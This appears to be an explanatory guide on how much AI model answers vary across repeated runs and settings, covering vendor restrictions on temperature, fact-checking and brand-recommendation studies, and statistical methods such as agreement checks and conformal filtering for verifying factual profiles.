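Anthropic removed developers' control over temperature, top-p and top-k in steps. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, it told developers to set temperature or top-p but not both. Claude Opus 4.7, released on April 16, 2026, accepts none of the three settings. Kim warns in *Claude Opus 4.7*, a guide for developers, that a request to Anthropic's API fails with an error if it sets any of them. Claude Sonnet 5 does not accept them either.

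OpenAI's reasoning models have a fixed temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone who tried a temperature of 0.1 with GPT-5 nano received the error "Only the default (1) value is supported." Another developer found by testing that GPT-5's chat version still accepted temperature and top-p settings.

| Model | What a developer can set |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Temperature or top-p, not both |
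| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5 | None of the three |
| GPT-5 nano | Temperature of 1 only |
| GPT-5 chat version | Temperature and top-p |
| Open-weight models run on vLLM or llama.cpp | Temperature, top-p, top-k and min-p |

One participant in the forum thread found no official reason for OpenAI's restriction and guessed that the system might adjust sampling by itself. Another thought temperature matters less when a model reasons first. Neither had evidence. A sensible reason would be to avoid the loops that greedy decoding tends to cause in long reasoning, but that is also a guess.

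Because of the removal, researchers who use an intermediary can unknowingly test a setting that has no effect. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, accepts a temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 and ignores it without an error. A researcher could therefore report answers at "T = 0" and "T = 1" that all came from the same setting, and the comparison would show no effect of temperature because the temperature never changed. Experiments on reasoning effort could have had the same problem, because until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored its own reasoning effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models.

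Developers now control how these Claude models answer mainly through the effort setting, which has five levels from low to max. Giordano and Razniewski showed with their benchmark that effort can affect the facts in a model's answers, though it is not a decoding setting.

### The same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. Its staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic topics, such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff compared the answers with their own benchmark answers and scored them on five criteria, including consistency, which Full Fact defines as giving "materially the same answer" over time and when the wording of the question changes.

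The definition does not count paraphrasing as inconsistency, so a low score should mean that the substance changed. Full Fact found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Many answers were reliable and accurate. The more common problems were outdated information presented as current and missing caveats. Several models described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. Comparing repeated answers would not reveal these problems if every answer shared them.

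An earlier Full Fact trial found larger changes. From February 2026, reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about a circulating claim just before publishing a fact check, then asked again afterwards. Full Fact counted 39 major errors in the first five months, some of which disappeared when the reporters asked again. Several models had treated a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, and all of them corrected the error once the fact check was online.

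Other answers replaced one error with another. Grok first claimed that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After the fact check appeared, it dropped that claim but wrongly stated that Mamdani was not the mayor. Two Gemini models continued to describe an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph, while a third Gemini model and Grok used the fact check to correct their answers.

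These changes are factual, but sampling probably explains few of the corrections. Some of the corrected answers cited an article that had not existed when the reporters first asked. Grok's new error is harder to explain, and could have come from a web page, a different version of the model or chance in sampling. Asking the question several times both before and after publication would have shown whether Grok made that mistake regularly or once.

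### Easy questions, right every time

Google DeepMind tested reliability more systematically with a set of 544 elementary prompts, released on November 24, 2026. A model scores well only if it repeatedly answers them correctly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) write in *Humanity's First Exam* that the usual benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how often it fails at simple things. Each prompt is a single question, answered without web search or other tools, so changing search results can't affect the answers.

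*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes 136 families of four prompts. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. One prompt shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

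Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and scored them on sets of four attempts. The table gives the results for the top five.

| Score | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in four, by family | 100% |
| Right all four times, by family | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score for being right every time, at 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Across all 18 models, the gap between the scores for being right at least once and being right every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

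Much of the gap at the top arises because a small error rate compounds over repeated attempts. If errors were independent, a model that was right 98% of the time would give four right answers in a row 92% of the time (0.98⁴), and one that was right 96% of the time would do so 85% of the time. The strict score is still useful because someone who fills in hundreds of profile fields will encounter those rare errors, but it isn't evidence of a separate weakness beyond the errors already reflected in the single-attempt score.

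The family score also combines two kinds of change. A model may answer the same prompt differently on two attempts, which is rerun variation. It may also answer the original prompt correctly every time but fail one variation of the prompt every time, perhaps because the objects in the picture are harder to see. The second kind lowers the family score even though repeating any one prompt would never change the answer.

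The questions are also unlike those in a factual profile. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols. Kelly and colleagues chose each original question partly because at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. This leaves models room to improve on the test, but the scores probably understate how reliable they are on easy questions in general. Fastowski and colleagues' selection works in the opposite direction.

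### Lists of recommended brands

Answers vary most when people ask for recommendations. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, a market research company, and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a start-up that tracks brands in AI answers, investigated whether such answers are stable enough to measure. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports that 600 volunteers put 12 identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search.

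The 2,961 runs took place in November and December 2025, with about 82 for each combination of prompt and service. One prompt asked for the best chef's knives for an amateur cook with a budget under $300. According to Momentic's *SparkToro*, the volunteers copied the answers into survey forms, and the brand names were then standardised.

Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that ChatGPT and Google had a less than 1 in 100 chance of returning the same list of brands in two runs. Claude repeated a list slightly more often. The lists varied in length, brands and order.

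The lists were still far from random. *Study* (2026), a news summary, reports that the share of runs in which a brand appeared was a statistically usable measure over 60 to 100 runs, which Fishkin had not expected. Volunteers also wrote their own prompts, and although the wording varied widely, the answers kept naming the same core group of brands. Gumshoe sells this kind of tracking and benefits from the conclusion that it works, but the same study casts doubt on another popular measure, a brand's position in the list.

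*AI Search Response Consistency*, by the search-rankings company Detailed, shows the same contrast for ChatGPT alone. One person asked five questions more than 100 times each. Brand consistency was 86%, but only 23% of the answers to a question contained exactly the same brands, and 7% had them in the same order. The 23% is much higher than SparkToro's figure. The questions differed, and having one person ask them all would remove some of the variety that SparkToro's hundreds of volunteers bring. The two figures may also use different definitions of a match.

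### Why recommendations vary more than facts

A service can recommend the same brand every time even if it almost never gives the same list twice. Suppose it always recommends one leading knife brand and picks four more at random from ten others, each equally likely. There are 210 ways to choose those four, so two runs name the same five brands about 0.5% of the time. If the order of all five is also random, two lists match exactly once in 25,200 pairs on average. The leading brand appears in 100% of the lists and each of the others in 40%. The average Jaccard similarity between two lists is about 0.37.

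The knives vary because the model spreads its probability over many acceptable answers. If the five items were instead the birth years of five famous people, which each have only one correct answer, and the model gave each correct year a probability of 0.999, two runs would agree on all five about 99% of the time. The length of the list alone therefore doesn't explain the variation.

Two lists of recommended knives can also differ without contradicting each other. If one includes a German brand and the other a Japanese one, each omits a brand the other includes, but both may be good advice. Most differences between the Babylon extractions were omissions of this kind. A changed ranking is closer to a contradiction, but there is no published value for "best" to check it against.

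A low repeat rate for recommendations is therefore weak evidence that a service would change a company's founding date from one run to the next. It is better evidence that the selective parts of a profile would change, such as a company's main competitors or a person's most important works. For those parts, the model has to choose a few items from many true ones, and a single run shows only one possible selection.

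### What else changes between two answers

Two runs on a live service can differ in other ways besides sampling, and users cannot control most of them.

Many services look up web pages before they answer, so an answer can change even under greedy decoding if a page changes or drops out of the search results. A project called Innovating for the Public Good collected 151,872 answers about the 2026 US midterm elections from seven services. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the answers contained 1,571,181 citations, about ten each. Accuracy differed substantially between services and between questions in English and Spanish.

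Companies also replace the model itself. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes an API name that always points to the current ChatGPT model. Between February 10 and August 6, 2026, it lists seven releases or updates under that name and its predecessors, about one a month. At that pace, a ten-week test would span two model changes. Someone who asked ChatGPT the same question in April and July could have received answers from different models.

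A provider can change how it runs a model without changing the model's weights. On February 3, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing only its serving software. Such changes can alter rounding and occasionally change a token in the answer. Reusing saved calculations from earlier prompts can have a similar effect, and in late May OpenAI began keeping these calculations longer by default.

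One service name may also cover several models or products. Full Fact could not tell which versions people use in the apps, so it sampled three Gemini models through the API. It requested ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 without specifying an exact model. In the brand study, the researchers used Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, and switched to its AI Mode when no summary appeared. *Can you trust AI?*, a test by the British consumer organisation Which?, found that AI Overviews and the Gemini chatbot performed differently, although Google runs both. If a service routes some requests to a faster model and others to a reasoning model, two users can get different answers from different models without knowing it.

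An app may also use the person's location, language, earlier conversations or saved preferences, so 600 volunteers typing the same sentence may have sent 600 somewhat different requests. Researchers can avoid most of this by using the API, but then they are no longer testing what the public sees, an objection OpenAI raised to Full Fact's trial. Google objected that the Gemini models in the trial were out of date and said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. But Google ran its retest later, when more fact checks may have been online, so it doesn't show what the website would have answered on the original day.

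Timing can help separate some of these causes. If someone sends ten identical requests within a few minutes, from one account and with web search off, the model and the personal context will probably stay the same, so differences among the answers come mostly from sampling and variation in the serving system. If batches sent in different weeks are each consistent but differ from one another, a model update is a more likely cause than sampling.

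This still doesn't measure the effect of a decoding setting, because every request uses the provider's default. Measuring it would require a second set of runs at another temperature, but users of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 nano can't change the temperature.

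## How to check a factual profile across runs

A profile builder can measure how stable a model is on a particular set of people, companies or places by repeating requests and comparing the answers claim by claim. Published experiments can't replace this measurement. The comparison shows which claims vary, but checking whether any claim is true requires an outside source.

### The procedure

1. Write one prompt that lists the fields the profile needs and allows the answer "unknown". Choose a dated model version, because a general name may point to a different model next month.
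2. Record the model version, the full prompt, every decoding setting, the length limit, whether web search was on, and the date and time.
3. Send the request ten times at one setting. Start a new conversation each time, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. This measures the rerun variation.
4. Send the same request ten times at each of the other settings, alternating between settings.
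5. Split every answer into claims, using the same method throughout.
6. Convert dates and amounts to a standard form, then match claims by meaning.
7. For each claim, count the runs that agree, the runs that leave it out and the runs that contradict it.
8. Compare the differences between settings with the differences within each setting.

A person should check a sample of the matches at each setting. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that automatic similarity scores understated, by a factor of up to 28, the differences in accuracy that human reviewers saw between models.

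At least one of the settings should have a temperature well above 0. On a server in deterministic mode, ten runs at T = 0 produce identical text, so they provide no more information than one run.

### How many runs are needed

If a different answer, such as another birth year, appears in a fraction q of runs, the chance that it appears in none of n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of runs with the variant | Missed by 5 runs | Missed by 10 runs | Missed by 14 runs | Runs needed for a miss rate below 5% |
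|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | below 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 4% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 23% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 49% | 59 |

Five runs are enough to find an even split between two answers, but they miss a one-in-five variant a third of the time.

The same formula gives an upper limit on how often a model might give a different answer from the one all the runs shared. If all ten runs agree, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, at 95% confidence. With 30 agreeing runs, the limit is about 10%. For larger samples, it is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

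These figures assume that the runs are independent. Requests sent together at T = 0 may share a batch on the server, and therefore the same rounding, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the table implies.

Comparing two settings takes more runs than finding a variant. If all ten runs at one setting give 1951 and seven of ten do at another, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 21% of the time. That figure drops below 5% only if the second count is five or fewer. Someone who tests 50 claims separately should expect two or three to pass a 5% test by chance.

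### Separating the setting from the reruns

A fair comparison uses pairs of runs. Suppose that at T = 0, nine runs give 1951 as the birth year and one gives 1957, while at T = 1, six give 1951 and four give 1957.

- Two runs at T = 0 disagree in 9 of 45 pairs, or 20%.
- Two runs at T = 1 disagree in 24 of 45 pairs, or 53%.
- A run at T = 0 and a run at T = 1 disagree in 42 of 100 pairs, or 42%.

If the setting made no difference, all three figures would be equal apart from chance. The 42% figure should therefore be compared with the average of the two within-setting figures, 37%, and it is only five points higher. Someone who made one run at each setting would have a 42% chance of seeing the year change and might blame the temperature.

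To test whether an excess could be due to chance, a program can shuffle the setting labels among the 20 runs many times and recalculate the excess each time. In this example, about 30% of shuffles give a split at least as uneven as the real one, so the data are not evidence that temperature changed the year. They don't rule out an effect either, because ten runs per setting are only enough to detect a large one.

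For a whole profile, the program can average the excess across all claims. It should shuffle complete runs rather than single claims, because claims in the same run tend to change together. It should compare omissions separately.

### A worked profile

The table shows six claims about Ilse Brandvold, the invented chemist, from ten runs at one setting. The last column gives the result of looking up each claim, which someone building a profile would not normally have.

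| Claim | Agree | Omit | Contradict | Decision from the counts | Result of looking it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Bergen | 9 | 1 | 0 | Keep | True |
| Founded her company in 1984 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Keep | False: it was 1986 |
| Born in 1951 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Check | True |
| Opened her first factory in Oslo | 4 | 3 | 3 | Check | No source found |
| Holds a patent on a primer | 2 | 8 | 0 | Check | True |
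| Has an honorary degree | 1 | 9 | 0 | Drop | False |

The birthplace appears in nearly every run and no run contradicts it, so it is reasonable to keep it if an occasional error would do little harm. The birth year needs a source because one run contradicts it. The factory's location also needs a source, and since none was found, it should be removed from the profile.

The patent and the honorary degree appeared in a similar number of runs. The patent claim is worth checking because a patent matters in a chemist's profile and a patent register is public and quick to search. The degree appeared once and matters less. Leaving it out saves the effort of checking it, but a single appearance doesn't show that a claim is false.

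The founding year is the only claim on which all ten runs agree, and it is wrong. The runs alone could not reveal the error, but a company register would, so a careful builder checks important dates against one even when the runs agree.

### Keeping only what most runs share

A simpler rule is to keep every claim that appears in more than half of the runs. For Brandvold, this keeps her birthplace and the false founding year but drops her birth year and her patent, which are both true.

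The result is very different if we count only the runs that address a claim. The birth year passes with five of six runs and the patent with two of two, but the factory also passes with four of seven, and the honorary degree with one of one. Neither rule separates the true claims from the false ones.

Majority filtering removes scattered errors. A false claim that appears in 10% of runs has about a 0.01% chance of appearing in at least six of ten runs. It also makes profiles more alike, as Giordano and Razniewski found when they kept only what three Babylon runs shared.

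However, the filter can't distinguish a rare error from a rarely mentioned fact. A true claim with a 30% chance of appearing in each run will appear in at least six out of ten only 5% of the time. With a threshold of three out of ten, the filter keeps the true claim 62% of the time and the false one 7%. A lower threshold therefore suits a builder who will check the remaining claims, while a strict majority suits one who wants a short, stable profile.

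### SelfCheckGPT

The idea that agreement indicates truth predates most current models. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) sampled multiple solutions to school mathematics problems and chose the most common answer. The share of solutions that agreed with that answer correlated closely with accuracy.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) applied this idea in *SelfCheckGPT*, using GPT-3 to write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, at T = 0. For each passage, they sampled another 20 at T = 1.0 and compared every sentence of the original with them. In the most accurate version, a language model judged whether each sampled passage supported the sentence. The sentence's score was the average of these judgments, with "no" counted as 1 and "yes" as 0, so a high score suggested an error.

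People had labelled 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. Manakul and colleagues used average precision to measure how well the method's score ranked these sentences. A perfect ranking gets 100, and a random one gets the percentage of sentences that belong to the target group. The method scored 93.4 for finding sentences with errors, against 73.0 for random ranking, and 67.1 for finding accurate sentences, against 27.0. It therefore helped with both tasks but was much less dependable for confirming that a sentence was true.

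Increasing the number of samples from four to 20 raised the correlation between the method's scores for whole passages and the human scores only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.78.

This version treats an omission as evidence of error, because a passage that doesn't mention a fact doesn't support it. A second version used an entailment model's scores for entailment and contradiction and ignored the neutral label. It did slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.74. GPT-3 made so many errors that a detail missing from the other passages was probably false. That may not hold for a current model, which can produce more true details than fit in one passage.

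*FactSelfCheck* (2025) later extended the method from sentences to single facts, so one wrong date need not cause a whole sentence to be flagged. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) tested consistency checks on competition mathematics as well as biographies. With GPT-4o as the judge, the score for identifying correct content was 74 on the biographies and 24 on the mathematics. Part of that gap is probably because a smaller share of the mathematics sentences were correct, which lowers the score expected from random guessing.

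### How well agreement predicts truth in newer models

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) measured agreement across five runs at T = 1.0 on four sets of short questions. The table gives the AUROC for using this agreement to tell right answers from wrong ones, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Questions | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Facts about popular and obscure subjects | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
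| Questions known to draw false answers | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Questions with no answer | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These figures slightly overstate how informative agreement is, because Chauhan tried six measures of agreement and reported the best for each combination. On trivia, agreement was much less informative for the two stronger models. Chauhan attributes this to these models repeating a larger share of their remaining errors. In the second row, agreement doesn't simply become less useful as models improve, so a result from one set of questions may not apply to another.

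The last row shows a risk in profiling obscure people. All three models gave confident, invented answers to 88% to 93% of the unanswerable questions. Chauhan also describes models that, when asked about an obscure person's occupation, settle on a common answer such as "politician" and repeat it in every run.

Reasoning models may need fewer runs if each answer includes a confidence rating. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open-weight models on 17 sets of mostly multiple-choice questions. In the humanities, the AUROC of agreement rose from 0.63 with two runs to 0.69 with five and 0.71 with eight. Averaging the agreement score and the model's stated confidence gave 0.75 with only two runs. Both measures did worse on history questions, which are closer to a profile. Agreement over eight runs scored 0.67,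 and the combined measure with two runs scored 0.69.

A profile builder can test whether agreement between runs predicts truth for their own subjects by looking up 50 claims that all the runs share, 50 that most share and 50 that only a few contain. If the share of true claims is about the same in each group, agreement is no guide to truth for that model and subject. Even if all 50 unanimous claims are true, the error rate among such claims could still be about 6%, by the same calculation as for the runs.

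### Errors that every run repeats

Repeating a question can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. In *SAC3* (2023), ChatGPT answered "Is pi smaller than 3.2?" wrongly every time. *SAC3* also describes a correct answer at T = 0 that looked doubtful because the samples at a higher temperature were wrong. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) still lists repeated errors as a weakness of agreement checks.

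*How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2024) is the largest comparison of models. The researchers tested 26 models on 3,000 questions answerable from Wikipedia and 3,000 about invented people and future events, which the models could not have learned to answer. Each model answered a question with greedy decoding, then answered 20 multiple-choice versions of it, each offering its original answer, three similar alternatives and "unsure". The researchers counted how often the model chose its original answer. Random choice would give 20%.

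The table shows that percentage for five models when the prompts included four worked examples.

| Model | Original answer right | Original answer wrong | Wrong, on invented people or future events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85 | 57 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 86 | 57 | 36 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 92 | 75 | 42 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 86 | 50 | 13 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruct | 93 | 75 | 43 |

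Every model repeated its right answers more often than its wrong ones, so consistency is some evidence that an answer is right. But the larger Llama models also repeated their wrong answers far more often than the smaller ones did. Across all 26 models, those that were more consistent when right also tended to be more consistent when wrong (correlation 0.78).

About 65% of the definite answers that the base version of Llama 3 70B gave to the Wikipedia questions were right. Keeping only the answers that the model chose again in one of the multiple-choice tests would raise this to about 70%, a small gain for a model that looks very consistent. But the test measures whether a model picks its own answer from a set of alternatives, so repeated open-ended runs could give different figures.

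*Too Consistent to Detect* compared repeated open-ended answers from Qwen and Llama models ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In larger models, errors that varied between runs were much rarer, but the number of errors repeated in all 15 samples stayed level or rose slightly. Semantic entropy detected the varying errors well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. For the repeated errors, its AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, as expected when all the samples agree.

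### What to combine with repetition

Changing the prompt can reveal instability that reruns miss. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, changed the structure of multiple-choice prompts, for example by shuffling the options. On a set of medical questions, each model's accuracy stayed nearly constant, but the chosen answer changed on more than half of the questions. The researchers took the option the model scored as most probable instead of sampling, so repeating any one prompt would have shown almost perfect agreement.

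Rewording also has limits, since most errors on questions about common misconceptions persisted when the prompt changed. Ganesh and colleagues also found that common methods for detecting errors mostly identified answers that would vary with the prompt, rather than answers that were wrong. For a profile, two or three neutral rewordings with a few runs each are probably more useful than many runs of one wording. Translating the prompt is a harsher test, but the Babylon runs changed so much with language that translation could make sound claims look doubtful.

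A second model can catch errors that the first one repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got wrong the same way every time. In that study, detection improved most when the second model was larger and from a different family, but the method reads the second model's internal values, so it requires open weights.

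Two models may still share a misconception from similar training data, so their agreement doesn't prove a claim is true, though disagreement is a good reason to look it up. In Chauhan's trivia test, GPT-4o was slightly better than agreement between runs at judging Llama 3 8B's answers (AUROC 0.84 against 0.81). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was no better than agreement between runs at judging GPT-4o's answers (both 0.65).

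Checking against outside sources is the strongest addition to comparing runs. When Manakul and colleagues replaced their 20 sampled passages with the first paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article, the correlation between their method's scores and human scores rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Original records, such as a company register, are better still, because several websites may have copied the same mistake.

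A builder who can't look up every claim can still estimate how many are false by combining many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones. Suppose an AI judge rates 92% of 2,000 claims as true. On a random sample of 100 of them, the judge rates 93% as true but a person finds only 88% true. The judge's figure was five points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 87%. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to several judges with different prices and calculates how to divide a budget among them. The result is an average for the collection and doesn't identify the false claims.

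### When the settings cannot be changed

Some services fix the temperature or hide it. The builder can still measure how much answers vary between runs at the provider's default, split the answers into claims and make the same counts. The calculations for the number of runs still apply. But the builder can't compare settings, so they can report that a birth year varied in three runs out of ten but not how much of that variation came from the temperature.

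The record should list the settings as "provider's default" instead of assuming a value. The builder should send all the runs within a short period, with web search off.

If the service offers a reasoning effort setting, the builder can test it separately. Runs with reasoning models are slow and expensive. Del and colleagues' results suggest making a few runs, asking for a confidence figure with each answer, and spending the rest of the budget on reworded prompts and sources.

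### Filtering claims to a stated error rate

Majority filtering uses a threshold chosen by judgement. Conformal methods calculate it from answers people have already checked, so that the filtered answers meet a stated error rate. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) introduced the version that removes claims from an answer. With agreement between runs as the score, this version would work as follows.

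1. Collect answers about n subjects of the kind the profiles will cover. Split them into claims, and score each claim by the share of other runs that contain it.
2. Have people label every claim as true or false.
3. For each answer, find the score of its highest-scoring false claim. The filter must remove everything up to that score to leave the answer free of errors.
4. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest. To allow errors in a share α of answers, take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
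5. In each new answer, remove every claim that scores no higher than this threshold.

With 19 checked answers and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 18th of the 19 scores. At least 90% of new filtered answers should then contain no false claims. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 checked answers, because with fewer, the required position would be past the end of the list of scores.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores make the filter remove more claims. The worst case is a false claim repeated in every run. Its score is 100%, so the filter can remove it only by removing every claim. Suppose 1% of claims are false and repeated in every run. If they occur independently, about 39% of 50-claim profiles contain at least one, so a 90% guarantee based on agreement alone would leave every profile empty.

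*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) describes a milder form of this problem with biographies, where the available scores were only weakly related to whether claims were true. To avoid removing too many claims, the researchers allowed up to three false ones in each biography and aimed to keep at least 80% of the original claims.

An empty answer counts as free of errors, so the guarantee doesn't ensure a useful profile. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, note that filtered answers can be incomplete, and that repairing them with a language model may introduce new false claims. Their method favours complete answers whose claims all have high scores, and allows the model to abstain. Removing one claim can also leave another without its basis, as when "she sold it in 1999" remains after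 the company's name is removed. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to make sense together.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new subjects could be swapped with the checked ones without changing the statistics. A threshold based on famous scientists therefore doesn't carry over to local politicians. Even when the assumption holds, the stated error rate is an average over subjects, so answers about obscure people can have far more errors than that if answers about famous people have fewer.

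Changing how the answers are produced can also break the assumption. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) names a reworded question and a different model as possible causes. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) argues that the test should include the configuration used to run the model. A threshold calculated from answers at T = 0 therefore has no guarantee at T = 1. After changing the temperature, prompt or model version, the builder needs to check new answers and calculate a new threshold.
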